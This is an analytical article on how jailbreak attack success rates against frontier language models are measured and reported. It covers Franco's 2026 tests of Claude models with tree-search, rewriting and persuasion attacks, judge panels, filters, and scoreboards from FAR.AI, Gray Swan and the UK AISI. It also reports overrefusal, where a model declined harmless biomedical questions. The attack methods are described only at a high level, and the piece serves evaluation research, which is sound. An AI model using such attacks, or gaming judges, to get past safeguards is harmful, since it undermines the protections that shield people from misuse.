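| Takemoto, any of 24 prompts | March to November | 424 days |

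The first three rows describe the same prompts on the same product, but their figures differ because the success rate stayed almost level and then fell sharply at an update instead of declining smoothly. The last row covers the same snapshots as the third, but its half-life is more than four times as long, largely because it uses a different counting rule. None of these figures would have helped predict the next update.

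If companies release models as fixed snapshots, we should expect jailbreak success rates to change in steps. A jailbreak should keep working at about the same rate until the model or its filters change. Its success rate over time therefore depends on how often the company makes changes and how much each change affects the attack. A company could also make changes far more often than it releases models. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. Success rates might then fall in many small steps that look like a smooth curve, and outsiders would have no release dates to explain them.

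A more useful half-life might be the time until half of a group of jailbreaks no longer work. To measure it, researchers would need to re-test a defined group on a regular schedule, because tests in June and November alone can't show when between those dates a jailbreak failed. They would also need to know the dates of updates, including changes to filters and model names reassigned to new versions.

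The judge would have to stay the same throughout, which is hard to guarantee with a hosted model. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge, and the name seems to have pointed to the same snapshot throughout their fortnightly tests. If it had switched to a different one, success rates could have jumped on every target at once even though the targets hadn't changed. Saving all the responses would help, because researchers could then run a new judge on the old ones too.

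Whether a jailbreak has stopped working depends on the success rate chosen as the threshold for failure. On the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, about 71% of the prompts from Shen's major families had failed at a threshold of 10%, and all of them had at 50%. The threshold should probably depend on the attacker, because someone who can retry easily may still find a 5% success rate useful.

An average based only on jailbreaks that failed during a study makes jailbreaks seem shorter-lived than they are, because it leaves out those that still work when the study ends. If researchers follow ten jailbreaks for a year and four stop working, after two, three, three and four months, those four lasted three months on average. But the half-life of all ten is more than a year, because six still work at the end.

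Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical research, handles such cases. At each re-test, let n be the number of jailbreaks still under observation and d the number that have just stopped working. The usual estimate is

share still working = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Suppose 2 of 10 jailbreaks fail at the first re-test, so 80% still work. A company then withdraws the model that 3 of the remaining 8 were aimed at, leaving 5 to re-test. If 1 of those 5 fails at the next re-test, the estimated share still working is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Counting the 3 lost cases as failures would give 40%, even though nobody knows whether those jailbreaks would have stopped working.

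This calculation assumes that withdrawals are unrelated to how well the jailbreaks work, which may be false for AI models. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 days after a widely publicised jailbreak. If companies tend to withdraw the models that are easiest to break, the jailbreaks researchers lose track of will be unusually effective, and the estimate for the rest will be too low.

This kind of measurement is further along in software security. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies survival analysis to flaws in the Linux operating system. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) covers a large collection of Apache software libraries and reports a median of 117 days between a flaw's public disclosure and the first release without it. Researchers can calculate such figures because public databases list the flaws and the affected versions, and old versions remain available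 with their release dates. Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of jailbreaks.

Even with good records, the figures depend on how researchers treat awkward cases. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025), a study of another large software collection, marks a flaw as unpatched if no later release fixed it, and its method doesn't account for flaws that return after a fix. Both problems would probably be worse for jailbreaks. A software flaw is usually either present in a version or absent from it, whereas a jailbreak may work on 40% of requests in one version, 5% in the next and 20% in the third.

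## Three Claude models under the same attacks in 2026

The most detailed evidence that an update can weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks comes from three of Anthropic's Claude models. Nicola Franco, who heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The first version of the study, which AI4I announced in June in *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026), covered only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The revised version uses new judges and adds Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September.

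The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybercrime, fraud, misinformation and child safety. During each attack, a fast scoring model flagged possible successes. Five judge models from different vendors then reviewed every flagged response. A response counted as a success only if at least four of them classified it as harmful.

| Attack | How it works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
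|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | A second model writes several prompts, drops the weak ones and builds on the rest | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | A single rewording argues for the request, with no feedback from the target | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search and persuasion combined | | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | A second model revises a prompt after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
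| Static templates | Six fixed transformations, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Only the search and persuasion attacks ran in full on all three models, so the combined row is the fair comparison. The newest model did worst in that row. Repeated rewriting covered 38 of the 55 request subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, where a software fault stopped it early.

The combined figures give equal weight to two attacks with very different results. Search broke Opus 4.8 on 667 requests and Fable 5.1 on 685, a difference chance could easily produce. Fable 5.1 came last because persuasion worked against it on 597 requests, compared with 235 for Opus 4.8. A tester who ran only the search would have found the two models about equally resistant.

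The success rate also depends on the mix of requests. On cybersecurity requests, the combined rate was 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1, so a test limited to that subject would have made Fable 5.1 look far safer than Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's highest rate was 45.6%, on requests about psychological manipulation. Fable 5 had the lowest rate overall but the highest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

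### Attacks that score almost zero

Franco sent each request through all six static templates, which made 46,956 attempts on each model. Only 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. These rates are so close to zero that they show little about how the models differ. This is a floor effect, the opposite of the ceiling effect that many retries produce.

A single persuasive rewording broke Opus 4.8 about 18 times as often as a static template did, and tree search broke it 50 times as often. Part of tree search's advantage comes from having more tries, but the six templates together would have broken only 1.0% of the requests to Opus 4.8 even if every success had been on a different request. A benchmark built on these templates would make both models look nearly unbreakable.

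The two models would also be hard to tell apart on a benchmark of ordinary size. With 400 attempts on each, the expected number of successes is 0.7 for Opus 4.8 and 0.1 for Fable 5. If the attempts are independent, there is a 44% chance that both models score zero. Franco could tell them apart only because the test was more than a hundred times larger.

FAR.AI's leaderboard has a similar problem at the top. It counts universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that unlock a wide range of forbidden requests. Timm and colleagues found none for Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, so all four tie at zero. This is useful information about a particularly dangerous kind of attack, but it doesn't show whether any of the four is harder to break than the others on individual requests. Franco's results suggest that Fable 5 is harder to break than Opus 4.8, at least when attempts that get no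 answer count as failed attacks.

### How many judges must agree

Franco kept every judge's verdict, which makes it possible to recalculate the combined rates under other voting rules.

| Judges who must call the response harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
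| At least 4 (the rule Franco used) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 has the highest if one or two votes are enough to count a success, and Fable 5.1 has the highest from three votes upward. The order changes because the judges disagreed more about Opus 4.8's answers. Requiring five votes instead of one removes 87% of the successes counted against Opus 4.8 but only 59% of those counted against Fable 5.1.

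GPT-6 Astra Pro, Qwen3.8 Max, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each judged between 58% and 67% of the flagged responses harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash judged only 20% harmful. Under the four-of-five rule, when Gemini voted no, a response counted as harmful only if the other four judges all voted yes. A unanimous rule would count at most 20% of flagged responses as harmful because of Gemini's votes. Without human labels, nobody can tell whether Gemini judged too few responses harmful or the others too many, so the true rate for Opus 4.8 could be nearer 1% or nearer 9%.

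The panel also rejected 6% of the successes that the first-stage scorer flagged in the search on Fable 5.1, but about 85% of those it flagged during repeated rewriting on Opus 4.8. Judging from the published percentages, the scorer had counted about 49% of the rewriting attempts on Opus 4.8 as successes, and the panel cut this to 7.7%. Repeated rewriting aims to satisfy the scorer, so judge hacking may explain many of these false alarms. With the scorer alone, the success rates for search and persuasion combined would have been about 10.6% on Opus 4.8 and 10.0% on Fable 5.1, and Opus 4.8 would have ranked last.

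Changing the panel of judges changed the results even for the two original models. In Franco's June version, three judges voted and two had to agree. Search attacks succeeded 11.51% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 6.10% on Fable 5. Those rates fell to 8.52% and 5.02% when the new judges reviewed what appear to be the same responses. One of the original three judges had confirmed at least 99% of the cases it reviewed, so a yes from either of the other two was usually enough. But the new panel counted more successful rewriting attacks on Fable 5, 177 instead of 162.

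Judges from five vendors should protect against the blind spots of any one company's model, but probably less than the number five suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The models often made the same mistakes. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

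effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With an error correlation (φ) of 0.391, nine judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and five provide about as much as 2. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Errors in judging jailbreaks may be more or less correlated than this. φ can't be calculated for AI4I's panel because that requires knowing when the judges are wrong, which their agreement doesn't show.

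### Attempts that drew no answer

An empty response can't be harmful, so it counts as a failed attack. Across search and persuasion, Opus 4.8 returned text (including written refusals) in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in 56.1%.

The overall rate therefore combines two quantities:

success rate = share answered × success rate among answered attempts

Franco gives the success rates among answered attempts, and dividing the overall rates by them gives the share answered for each attack.

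| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, share answered | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Search, success among answered | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, share answered | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion, success among answered | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Under search, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 comes mostly from answering less often. If Fable 5 had answered as often as Opus 4.8 and its failure rate when answering had stayed the same, its overall score would have been 8.2% instead of 5.0%, close to Opus 4.8's 8.5%. Fable 5.1 remains somewhat worse than both. In one passage of the study, the adjusted gap between the two Fable models is given as "exactly zero", but the study's table lists 9.7% and 12.1%.

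The models' rates under persuasion still differ after the adjustment. Fable 5.1's rate among answered attempts is about three times Opus 4.8's and almost 14 times Fable 5's.

The adjusted rates can also mislead, because the attempts that drew no answer weren't a random sample. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 requests, and its developer adds a filter that silently blocks 40 requests the model would have refused anyway. The model still gives 10 harmful answers, but the success rate among answered requests rises from 10% to 17%. If the 40 blocked requests had instead included 8 of the 10 that drew harmful answers, the rate would have fallen to 3%. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 answered different sets of attempts, so their nearly equal adjusted rates under search don't prove that the underlying models are equally resistant.

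### Whether silence should count as safety

Anthropic's filters probably caused many of the empty responses. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the Fable models run with safety classifiers that can decline a request. If a classifier does so before the model has written anything, the developer's program receives a normal reply with no content. The June 2026 copy of the guide describes the same behaviour, so it was already in place around the time of the first tests. Franco doesn't say what caused the empty responses, and some may have been technical failures.

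If filters did cause most of them, the test included part of the protection Anthropic uses in practice, even though, according to the study, it didn't model production safeguards such as output filters. Filtering would also help explain why both Fable models did so well on cybersecurity, one of the subjects the classifiers cover.

An empty reply is useless to someone attacking through the developer interface, so it seems right to count it as a failed attack and credit the company for a filter that works. But another model may still answer the query. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, Anthropic's launch announcement for the first Fable model, said that Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics instead. According to Anthropic's help pages, its apps make this switch automatically, but developers have to set it up themselves.

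Fable 5's rate with the switch turned off can't be used as its rate with the switch turned on. Under search, 48% of attempts on Fable 5 got no answer. If all of these had gone to Opus 4.8 and succeeded at its average rate of 8.5%, they would have added about 4 percentage points to Fable 5's 5.0%. The combined system would have scored about 9%, slightly worse than Opus 4.8 alone. The real figure could be well above or below this rough estimate, because the filters don't choose requests at random and the apps add their own safeguards.

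A model can also refuse harmless requests, which makes it less useful. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 declined medical and biological test questions far more often than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8. When it did answer, it was at least as accurate as they were. On one set of medical questions with images, it scored 80.2%, compared with 62.3% and 55.0% for the older models.

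People who test models' capabilities also have to decide how to count refusals and answers from a substitute model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One included the answers that Opus 4.8 gave in its place, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. A filter that blocks too much would lower the second score but improve a jailbreak score. Maple and colleagues note that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe" and therefore recommend reading safety results alongside capability results.

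Fable 5's 56.1% may also be out of date. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining the biology classifier after launch to block far fewer harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often on cybersecurity. A looser filter would help explain why Fable 5.1 answered more of Franco's attempts. It would also tend to raise the model's jailbreak success rate, even if the underlying model had become no more likely to comply.

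### Whether Fable 5.1 really became easier to break

The looser filter seems unlikely to explain the whole rise under persuasion. Fable 5.1 answered about 1,500 more persuasion attempts than Fable 5 did. If nothing else in its behaviour had changed, nearly all of its 564 extra successes would have had to come from requests on which Fable 5 had returned nothing. Between 19% and 38% of those newly answered requests would have had to succeed, depending on how far the two sets of answered requests overlap, compared with 0.7% of the others. That is possible, since some subjects had very high success rates.

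Fable 5.1 also did worse than Fable 5 in Anthropic's own tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. These tests used no jailbreaks and left out the additional production filters, so they measured the model's own behavior. Anthropic's reviewers also judged Fable 5.1 somewhat more easily swayed by framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate, and the persuasion attack uses a similar approach.

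Franco changed the attacker as well as the target, which is a serious problem for the comparison. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer, 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model wrote those for Fable 5.1. Both had been modified to remove their refusals. Franco switched because the first attacker was no longer the strongest available, so some of Fable 5.1's higher rate may come from better prompts.

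Franco gives reasons to think that the new attacker doesn't explain the whole difference. The two attackers are similar in size, though a newer model can easily write better prompts than a slightly larger, older one. The rise was also concentrated in persuasion, whereas a stronger attacker should raise the success rate for every kind of attack. But a stronger attacker could help persuasion more than search, because persuasion gets only one prompt and so depends heavily on how well the attacker writes. A search can recover from a poor first prompt by trying others.

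The remaining reason is that the success rate of search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer. But the scorer that guides the search also changed. For Fable 5.1, the attacker model scored the results of its own prompts, which may have led the search in different directions or caused it to miss successes. Persuasion successes on the same requests rose from 1 to 34. Combined successes on child-safety requests were 77 on Fable 5 and 75 on Fable 5.1, so this category shows no clear overall improvement.

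For all three models, the panel saw only responses that the scorer had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not find any harmful answers the scorer had missed. Franco calls the published rates lower bounds, which is right only if the panel made few false alarms, and nobody has checked that with a large human audit. Franco read a small sample of unanimous verdicts. About a fifth of the responses opened with a refusal or a warning, but most of these went on to supply what the attacker wanted, so someone who read only the first lines would have reached the opposite verdict.

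Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but the 18-fold difference between 7.63% and 0.42% isn't a reliable measure of how much easier. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would give a much better estimate, but Franco hasn't done so. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is better supported because both models faced the same attacker and scorer. Hall's count of working jailbreaks also fell sharply between those two models, consistent with the trend Huang and colleagues found within model families.

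The loss may matter less to people using Anthropic's own apps than to customers who build on the bare model. With the instructions it adds on claude.ai, Anthropic measured harmless-response rates of 99.53% for Fable 5.1 and 99.54% for Fable 5, again on plain requests. Franco tested the models only through a developer interface, so it is still unknown whether those instructions would stop the persuasion attack.

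## How system cards and outside testers report attack success

Most people who need to know how well a model resists jailbreaks rely on developers' system cards or a handful of public scoreboards, rather than studies as detailed as Franco's. These cards and scoreboards give results in percentages, dollars or hours. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

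### Jailbreaks by users and instructions hidden in documents

System cards cover two kinds of attack that are easy to confuse. In a jailbreak, the user wants a harmful answer and tries to get past the safeguards. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider targets the user by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document, and the attack succeeds if the model follows them while working for the user. A model that is good at refusing to explain how to build a weapon may still follow a hidden instruction to forward someone's files.

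Developers usually keep the two apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate headings for them. So does Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, judging by the outline that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz follows in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But people call both results attack success rates, so the distinction can be lost when someone quotes a number.

The table lists some of the developers' figures and the conditions given with them. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from two separate VentureBeat articles. The GPT-6 Sol figure comes from *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (Bao, 2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's October system card. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from OpenAI's description of that model's safeguards. A dash means the condition wasn't given with the figure, though the full system card may include it.

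| Model | Attack | Result | Tries | Attacker | Extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Hidden instructions, coding | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% succeeded | 1, 10, 100 | Gray Swan's adaptive attacker | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Hidden instructions, graphical interface | 17.8%, 78.6% succeeded | 1, 200 | – | Off |
| Opus 4.6 | Hidden instructions, graphical interface | 57.1% succeeded | 200 | – | On |
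| GPT-6 Sol | Hidden instructions | 97.13% resisted | – | OpenAI's automated attacker | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | 91.5% refused | – | – | – |

Only the GPT-6 Astra row measures jailbreaks. Comparing its 91.5% with the 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol would mean comparing resistance to different threats, even though both numbers come from OpenAI.

The Opus 4.6 results also depend heavily on the number of tries. About a fifth of the test scenarios had no successful attack in 200 tries. If every scenario had a 17.8% chance of failing on each independent try, about 86% would have failed after ten tries and practically all after 200. The model seems very vulnerable in some scenarios and firmly resistant in others. Anthropic's extra safeguards stopped about a quarter of the breaches that 200 tries would otherwise have produced.

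VentureBeat's figures for the two Claude models also show opposite patterns. Opus 4.5 often failed in coding environments but had a 0% attack success rate in computer use with extended thinking. Opus 4.6 had a 0% rate over 200 tries in a restricted coding environment but often failed in the graphical interface. The reversal could come from differences in the test environments or in the models, and running both models through the same tests would show which.

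Bao reports that OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red in the tests behind its 97.13% score, and that OpenAI also trains models on such attacks to make them more resistant. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol against GPT-Red before testing it, the score measures resistance to that particular attacker, and a different one might succeed more often.

### New tests for new models

The tests in a company's system cards change from one card to the next, so the cards are not a continuous record. Anthropic added harder safeguard tests in its card for Opus 4.6. For Claude Sonnet 5, it revised its multi-turn tests, in which the attacker can keep the conversation going, to reflect changes in how attackers behave.

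OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, has headings for both static and multi-turn jailbreak tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, has a heading for multi-turn tests but not for static ones.

Such changes make sense because a static test shows little about how new models differ when nearly every attack in it fails, as with Franco's six templates. But if a model scores 95% on last year's test and its successor scores 90% on a harder one, the drop doesn't show that the newer model is weaker.

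An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the type of test. The security and networking company Cisco attacked 15 models with single prompts and then with conversations of several turns. The success rate rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% over several turns for GPT-5.4, and from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast each rose by more than 54 percentage points, but the rates for all three of Amazon's Nova models fell. A developer that switched from one type of test to the other could therefore make its next model look much better or much worse.

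Re-running the older model on the new test solves this problem. OpenAI's 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra is far more informative alongside the 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set of tests. Bao also reports that GPT-6 Sol and Luna resisted multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget OpenAI tried. That is stronger evidence than a comparison at one budget, because the ranking of two models can reverse as the number of tries grows.

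OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on testing by its own staff and outsiders. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. In a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it adjusted both new models' refusals for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. A customer can therefore learn little about GPT-6.2 Astra from the 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced.

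### The same model with the filters on and off

SecureBio, an outside organisation that works on biological risks, found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra that a test of the finished product would have missed. It received access on 26 October. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its testers had variants with all production safeguards, one with the separate biological filters turned off, and one with no biological safeguards.

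With the filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them. After SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. All the variants always refused when the production safeguards were on.

This test measured refusals, but the lesson applies to jailbreaks too. A tester with access only to the full product would have recorded no harmful answers before or after the repair. In the early variant, nearly all the protection came from the filters, so an attacker who got past them would have met almost no further resistance.

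The snapshot's name would not have shown the difference either. SecureBio describes its variants as having the same underlying checkpoint but different safeguard configurations, so a tester needs to know both to repeat a result.

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can use Mythos for beneficial work in those fields, so a success rate measured on Fable can't be applied to Mythos, even though the weights are identical.

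Sometimes a different model from the one named in the report gives the harmful answer. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, says that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model that takes over when the safeguards step in. If so, Anthropic could change Fable 5.1's attack success rate just by choosing a different fallback.

These documents can also change after publication, so a citation should include the revision date. Anthropic revised its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it and, among other things, corrected figures that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". Google DeepMind publishes full results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards, so it matters which document someone cites for Google's models.

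### FAR.AI puts a price on a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak. In the week of 13 July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 static jailbreaks on each of four models. A program assembled 1,000 at random from a pool of known techniques, and experts guided the choice of the other 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

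| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

In its simplest form, the calculation is

cost of finding one = cost of testing one candidate / share of candidates that are universal

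About one random candidate in 16 was universal on Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also correct for jailbreaks that largely duplicate each other.

FAR.AI says in its launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every area tested. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because a jailbreak needed to pass the 75% mark in only one area, and jailbreaks found by random search tended to work in only one area.

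The price applies to an attacker who combines techniques at random. With expert guidance, 77% of the candidates were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini, so an expert would typically have needed only one or two tries. The expert's time would cost something, but the dollar figures clearly overstate how hard these two models are to jailbreak for someone who knows what to try. The ranking looks more reliable than the prices, because random and expert-guided attacks agreed closely on where the safeguards were weakest, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and five areas.

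The $14,000 figure is a different kind of estimate, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak whose cost it could calculate. When none of n random candidates works, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 candidates, that is 0.3%, or about one in 330. The lower limit on cost is calculated from this kind of upper limit, so it depends on how many candidates the testers tried. If they had tried 10,000 and still found nothing, the lower limit would have been roughly ten times higher, even though the models were the same.

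The limits also apply only to this pool of techniques, which excludes attacks that adapt to the target. Timm and colleagues describe those attacks as powerful but often more complex and expensive.

### Gray Swan counts single attempts on private requests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public jailbreaking competitions, reports the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt. Its two benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models and include both single prompts and longer conversations. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had these results for three new models:

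| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A one-attempt rate is useful for comparing models, but it gives only a very rough idea of how often a persistent attacker would succeed. After 100 independent tries, the success rate against GPT-6.2 Astra on the chemical items could be anywhere from 1.4% to 76%, depending on how the chance of success varies between items.

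Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't include them in training data, even by accident. A model trained on the items may refuse them without being any better at refusing similar requests. The research group Scale Labs splits FORTRESS, its test of harmful and harmless requests, into a public set and a private one. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public one was probably trained on it.

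When the test requests are private, outsiders can't check them and have to trust the company that wrote them. Chouldechova and colleagues could check Chu's political requests against OpenAI's policy only because the list was public. The protection from keeping requests private may also weaken with use, because testing a hosted model means sending them to its developer's servers, where a developer that keeps logs could find them.

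The attacks come from Gray Swan's competitions, which have paid out more than $1 million in prizes. In the newest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or on 2.8% of attempts. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the benchmark results, because the competition counts each message as an attempt. A jailbreak that takes ten messages to set up would be one success in ten attempts, whereas a benchmark could count the whole conversation as one attempt.

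Success also varied widely between attackers, which the average doesn't show. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded even once, though participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent just 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Many who failed may have given up early, but skill must also have mattered a great deal, so the average rate is much too low for a skilled attacker.

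### Artificial Analysis adds the harmless requests

A model can score perfectly on any of these tests by refusing everything. The testing company Artificial Analysis tries to prevent this in its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the first. The index includes four public tests and one of the company's own, which measures whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreak techniques are used.

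Suppose that refusals count twice as much as answers. One invented model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 68% of harmless ones. Another scores 88% on both. Then

first model = (2 × 98 + 68) / 3 = 88

second model = (2 × 88 + 88) / 3 = 88

The scores are equal, but the second model fails to refuse six times as many harmful requests. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers might reasonably consider the two models equally good, but someone assessing the risk of a chemical attack would need to see the two parts of the score separately. Scale Labs reports both on its FORTRESS leaderboard, which ranks models by how much harmful content they produce and shows the score for refusing harmless requests in brackets.

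Only one of the index's five parts was designed to test resistance to jailbreaks, so a change in the total may have nothing to do with jailbreaks. Artificial Analysis also limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. This avoids arguments about what a model should refuse, but it leaves out areas such as manipulation, where Franco found some of the highest success rates.

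The company tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open-weight models itself without separate safety filters. This matches what an attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without filters. The scores therefore compare what attackers can get from each model, but they can't show which developer did better at training its model to refuse.

### The UK AI Security Institute counts hours

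The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own experts look for universal jailbreaks and records how long they need. In December 2025, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the team took about 10 minutes to break the first of two models released six months apart, and more than seven hours to break the second. By then, the institute had jailbroken every model it had tried.

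The time experts need for a jailbreak depends largely on what they are trying to get from the model. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes. Davies attributes the difference to developers' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects. A system card can therefore show excellent results while people post harmful answers from the same model online, because they may be asking about subjects that the developer protected less. Between companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

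The fortyfold increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is encouraging, but the two times aren't directly comparable. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes were mostly the time needed to try it. The team may have had to develop a new attack for the second model. A model with one known vulnerability can be broken in minutes even if finding another would take days.

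The time needed to break a model also depends on the attackers' skill. The institute's team has been improving its methods for two years, and Davies expects attacks to keep getting more sophisticated. If the experts were faster by the time they tested the second model, the seven-hour figure understates how much harder that model was to break. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones.

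The institute also compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack, using data from a competition it had run with Gray Swan. More capable models tended to resist slightly better, but scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable successor therefore won't necessarily be harder to jailbreak.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in several tests

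GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both OpenAI's tests and FAR.AI's, with results that seem to contradict each other.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity jailbreaks | Refused 59% of requests |
| OpenAI, severe chemical and biological threats | Safe-refusal score of 0.954 |
| OpenAI, chemical and biological requests with both good and bad uses | Safe-refusal score of 0.945 |
| FAR.AI, random and expert-guided jailbreaks | No universal jailbreak in 1,500 |

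According to the first row, the model failed to refuse about 41% of jailbreak attempts seeking help with hacking. Yet FAR.AI, which included cybersecurity in its tests, could not find any reliable jailbreak.

The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak partly explains this. Ten jailbreaks that each worked on 41% of requests would average 41%, but none would be universal. The average alone can't rule out universal jailbreaks, though, because four jailbreaks that always worked and six that almost never did would have about the same average.

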